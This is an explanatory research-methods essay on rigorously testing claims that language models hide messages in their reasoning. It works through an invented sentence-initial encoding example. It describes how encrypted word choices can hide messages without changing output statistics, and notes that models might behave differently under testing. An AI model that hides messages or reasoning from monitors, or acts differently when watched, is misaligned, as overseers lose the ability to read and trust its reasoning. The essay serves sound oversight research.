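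No test can detect hidden messages if texts with and without them have identical distributions. Any test amounts to a list of the texts it would flag, and a text with a message is exactly as likely to be on that list as one without. The detection rate therefore equals the false positive rate, and by Bayes' rule a flag leaves the probability of a message at the base rate.

A sender can hide a message without changing how often the model picks each word. Suppose a model would write "big" half the time and "large" the other half. The sender could encrypt the message, so that its bits look like coin tosses to anyone without the key, and write "big" for each 0 and "large" for each 1. The words would look as random as before, but a receiver with the key could read the message. The methods Dimgba and Williams tested did not preserve the model's probabilities in this way, though other researchers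 have designed methods that do.

A scan that finds nothing is therefore evidence only against methods the scan could have detected. A newer version of OutGuess, for example, was designed to preserve the statistics that Stegdetect examined, so Stegdetect could not find its messages. Preserving those statistics is a weaker requirement than Cachin's condition, because a different statistic might still reveal the messages. To check the condition itself, an investigator would need the innocent distribution, which nobody has for a reasoning model's chain of thought.

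The limit also depends on how many answers the investigator has. Nemecek and colleagues explain that a watermark can leave the distribution of any single answer unchanged and still make repeated answers to the same prompt more alike. An investigator could notice this lack of variety only by comparing many answers. Gloaguen and colleagues detected one kind of watermark this way, by giving a model the same prompt 1,000 times and counting the different answers.

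## How to test a new claim, step by step

Suppose a team suspects that the sentence openings in a language model's reasoning transcripts encode its answers. The team has 400 transcripts, four for each of 100 multiple-choice questions with options A to D. Someone reading them noticed that sentences beginning with H seemed more common when the model went on to choose B. The example is invented, but the arithmetic works the same way for a real claim.

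### State the claim and split the data

The team first decides which level of claim it is making. Here the claim is that the openings carry information about the answer. The team would need further evidence to show that the model uses the openings or means to hide anything in them.

The team then randomly splits the transcripts into two halves, each with 50 questions and 200 transcripts. All four transcripts for a question stay in the same half, because otherwise the second half would contain near copies of texts the team had already studied.

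In the first half, the team can try anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such exploratory work from its testing rules, because the work is meant to produce hypotheses. The team ends up with 40 decoders. One assigns A–F to option A, G–L to option B, M–S to option C and T–Z to option D, then picks the option whose letters start more sentences than usual. The others divide the alphabet differently or use only some of the sentences.

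The test statistic for each decoder is the number of transcripts in the second half where its prediction matches the model's answer. With four equally common answers, chance should produce about 50 matches out of 200.

### Match a comparison to each ordinary cause

Before opening the second half, the team lists ordinary reasons a decoder might score above 50 and chooses a comparison that would expose each one.

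| Ordinary cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| The decoder and the model both happen to favour the same option | Swap the sets of four answers between questions |
| The topic of a question affects both the openings and the answer | Shuffle answers only among the four transcripts for each question |
| Sentences openly name the answer, as in "Boron is the best choice" | Remove sentences that name an option, then repeat both shuffles |
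| The software treats the "B." in "option B. Next" as a sentence | Check the sentence divisions by hand in 20 transcripts |

Testing 40 decoders raises the chance of a false positive, because the team would announce a success if any one of them passed. Using several null models doesn't raise that chance, because a decoder has to pass the comparison with every null model.

### Shuffle by question

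Four transcripts for one question are not independent pieces of evidence. If the question is about helium, several sentences in each transcript may begin with H, and the model will probably give the same answer each time. A decoder that gets one transcript right by luck is then likely to get the other three right.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction for this to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from a model. If there are m samples per question and the correlation between them is ρ, the number of samples is divided by

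1 + (m − 1)ρ

With four transcripts per group and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the result's variance is 2.5 times what it would be if the transcripts were independent, so the 200 transcripts carry about as much information as 80 independent ones. If the team shuffled all 200 answers freely, the shuffled results would vary too little, and the real result would look more significant than it is. The false positive rate would be about 15% at a threshold of 0.05. At 0.00125, the threshold the team will need, it would be about 3%, more than 20 times the intended rate.

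Results in AI testing are often not independent of each other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. The software library *evalci* (2026) makes this kind of correction for repeated answers to the same question.

In a permutation test, the remedy is to shuffle by question. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes the two forms used in the table, exchanging whole blocks of data and shuffling only within each block. Exchanging whole blocks keeps the four answers to a question together, so the shuffled data have the same clumps as the real data. Shuffling within blocks removes any influence of the question, but a question contributes nothing if the model gave the same answer all four times. *Multi-level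 block permutation* reports that these restrictions control false positives even when observations depend strongly on one another, though they reduce power somewhat.

### Plant signals to measure power

The team now checks whether the test could find a code if there were one. It takes transcripts from the first half, picks some questions at random, and rewrites the sentence openings so that one decoder produces the right answer in all four transcripts. It then runs the whole test on these altered transcripts many times and counts how often the test detects the planted code.

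The table gives approximate results for 50 questions, with the correlation of 0.5 used above:

| Questions with a planted code | Detected when testing one decoder | Detected when testing all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 45% | About 5% |
| 20% | About 95% | About 50% |
| 30% | Over 99% | About 97% |

Testing 40 decoders makes it harder for any one of them to pass, because the threshold must be stricter. A decoder tested alone needs about 66 correct answers, while each of the 40 needs about 80. If one decoder had clearly done best in the first half, the team would have done better to test only that one. Adding questions would also help, much more than adding transcripts per question.

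These figures apply only to the kind of code the team planted. A model could use a subtler code, or behave differently when it detects a test. Kaur makes the same point about reference models used as positive controls, and adds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

### Write the plan down

The team then preregisters the test by publishing a plan that lists the decoders, test statistic, comparisons, threshold and rules for excluding transcripts. Because the transcripts already exist, someone outside the team should keep the second half of them until the plan is public.

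*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because researchers can try hundreds of versions and report one. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

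Researchers can explore first and then register whatever worked, so Vaccaro's template has them state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. A team could still lie, but its false statement would be on record. The invented team would report all 40 decoders, along with any it had dropped after looking at the first half.

*Reproducibility* (2025) also proposes that AI conferences and journals require preregistration, while acknowledging that it can lengthen projects and add stress. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes whether developers published a verifiable plan before building an evaluation, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) provides a checklist for planning studies and a template for reporting them. In interpretability, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes a project in which researchers set numerical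 pass marks before their analysis. When an explanation missed its mark, they could not quietly replace it with a weaker claim, and they credit some of their most useful results to these clear failures.

### Run the test once

With 40 independent decoders and no code, the chance that at least one would pass a threshold of 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

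0.05 / 40 = 0.00125

This keeps the chance of even one false positive to 5% at most, whether or not the decoders resemble one another.

The threshold also determines how many shuffles the team needs. With 199 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005, so no result could pass. With 999, the lowest is 0.001, which just passes, but a single shuffled result as large as the real one would raise it to 0.002, which fails. The team therefore uses 9,999 shuffles, so that a result can still pass when up to 11 shuffled results are at least as large as the real one.

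The best decoder identifies the answer in 84 of the 200 transcripts. Only 2 of the 9,999 shuffles do as well, so p is 3/10,000, or 0.0003. The decoder passes this comparison and the others at the same threshold.

Bonferroni is strict because it guards against even one false positive. A team that is screening many patterns and can tolerate a few false positives can instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits their expected share among the accepted results. The team would sort its 40 p-values from lowest to highest and compare the first with 0.05 × 1/40, the second with 0.05 × 2/40, and so on. It would then find the last p-value at or below its limit, and accept that result and all those before it.

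Suppose the four lowest p-values were 0.0010, 0.0020, 0.0040 and 0.0045, and all the others were above 0.05. The first four limits are 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375 and 0.005. The third value is above its limit, but the fourth is below its limit, so the procedure accepts all four. Bonferroni would accept only the first. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of related ones, so the procedure is less dependable when the decoders overlap in complicated ways. It is also better for producing a list of leads than for supporting a single announcement that the model has a code.

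### Change the openings

The team has evidence that the openings carry information. To test whether the model uses it, the team cuts each of the 200 transcripts off before the answer and has the model finish two reworded versions. One version has new initials that make the decoder name a different, randomly chosen option. The other is a control that keeps the original initials.

The model gives the newly encoded option in 9 of the 200 transcripts with changed initials and in 8 of the 200 controls. The results show no sign that the model reads the code, but the standard error of the difference is at least 2 percentage points, so the test could have missed a small effect.

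The pattern may be a by-product of how the model words its arguments. If the model tends to write "However" when it rejects option A and chooses B, the letter H will predict B without being a hidden message.

A large difference would also have been hard to interpret, because the new openings might have damaged the argument more than the control rewording did. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability papers that make causal claims to list the assumptions behind them, test at least one, and explain what would change if it were false. None of the ten papers they looked at had a section devoted to this. They picked those papers deliberately, so this is weak evidence of how common the problem is. In a further check of 30 papers, two people working mainly from abstracts agreed only 57% of the time on how well the papers disclosed their assumptions. But the proposal doesn't depend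 on those counts, because readers can't judge a causal claim without knowing what it assumes.

### Repeat it elsewhere

The next step is to generate new transcripts on another host or installation of the same model. When someone did this for DeepSeek's R1, most of its supposed gibberish disappeared. A second team should also write its own software for dividing the sentences and applying the decoder, because reusing the first team's program would repeat any errors in it.

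The second team has only one decoder to test, so its threshold is 0.05. But it should expect a smaller effect, because the best of 40 results was probably partly luck. If the true excess is half of what the first team saw, the decoder will be right about 67 times in 200. A test with another 50 questions would detect that excess only slightly more than half the time, so a negative result would be weak evidence against the decoder. A test with 200 questions and four transcripts for each would detect it about 97% of the time.

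If this test also succeeds, the two teams can report that sentence openings predict this model's answers better than chance on questions of this kind, but they would still have no evidence that the model uses a code.

### When nothing turns up

Some claims are about rare but obvious events, such as a complete hidden sentence. Suppose the team searches 300 transcripts, each for a different question, and finds none. If a fraction r of transcripts contained such a sentence, the chance of finding none would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 1%. The search therefore can't rule out a rate of up to about 1%.

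If no events occur in n independent cases, the upper 95% limit on the event rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. It works well for samples larger than about 30, but an exact calculation is better for smaller ones. For example, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives an upper limit of 13.9% for an AI evaluation with 0 false alarms in 20 cases.

The limit rises if the search misses some hidden sentences. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles from 1% to 2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting that it found none. The limit also rises if many transcripts are nearly identical. If the 300 transcripts came from only 75 questions, and the four for each question were nearly identical, the limit would be about 4% even with a perfect search.

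Kaur adds that a clean result applies to other kinds of prompts only if there is reason to think the model treats them alike. Company reports often leave out what readers need even for the simpler calculation. In its report on Claude 2, for example, Anthropic said the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. But the testers had collected five responses to each prompt, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Kaur proposes that every such report give the number of cases, the unit it counts, how strongly the cases depend on one another, and the test's success rate on a positive control.

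### How strict to be

Researchers disagree about how much evidence to require before taking a warning seriously. Summerfield and colleagues want control conditions and stated null hypotheses in research on AI scheming, partly because such claims attract lurid press coverage and can influence policy. They also note that after Terrace published his negative results on ape language, funders withdrew wholesale from the field. A false alarm can therefore damage a field's credibility as well as waste the effort spent checking it.

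Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the opposite mistake, demanding too much evidence before regulating, leads governments to neglect some risks. They also argue that defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels used such demands to delay action. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that if AI progresses very quickly and deceptive models are common, waiting for a clear danger may leave too little time to prepare. It also notes that preparing has costs and the danger may never materialise.

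Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception. They judged the overall case for loss of control "weakly plausible", mainly because the tests had been too artificial. They recommend looking for better evidence instead of dismissing the risk. But they warn that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous properties realistically without unacceptable risks, so they might never get strong evidence even if the danger is real.

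Much of this disagreement is easier to handle if researchers decide separately whether to investigate a claim and whether to announce it. Suppose the invented team had seen only the first half of its data. It expects about 1 in 1,000 suspicions of this kind to be right, and the result is ten times as likely if the outputs contain a code as if they don't. The chance of a code is then about 1%.

An investigation takes two weeks of work. If missing a covert signal would do as much harm as losing 1,000 weeks of work, investigating is worthwhile whenever the chance of a signal is above 2/1,000, or 0.2%, assuming the investigation would find it. A 1% chance is therefore high enough to go ahead. If the pattern could only be a harmless quirk, and missing it would do only four weeks' worth of harm, the chance would have to be above 50%. With a base rate of only 1 correct suspicion in 100,000, the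 chance would be about 0.01%, too low to justify investigating even a covert signal.

Kaur applies similar reasoning to releasing a model. A regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% then takes 915 prompts without a failure. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 from half that rate takes about 92,000.

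The team needs the same evidence to announce a code in all these cases, because the harm a signal could do doesn't affect whether it exists. The result must pass the corrected threshold, ordinary explanations must be ruled out, and someone else must replicate it. The standard also shouldn't depend on the team's guess at the base rate, since readers will have different guesses. If the team reports its false positive rate and power, readers can use their own guesses to work out how likely the claim is to be true. Before it has that evidence, the team can tell the model's developer that it has a lead with perhaps a 1% chance of being real, and ask for the access it needs to check.
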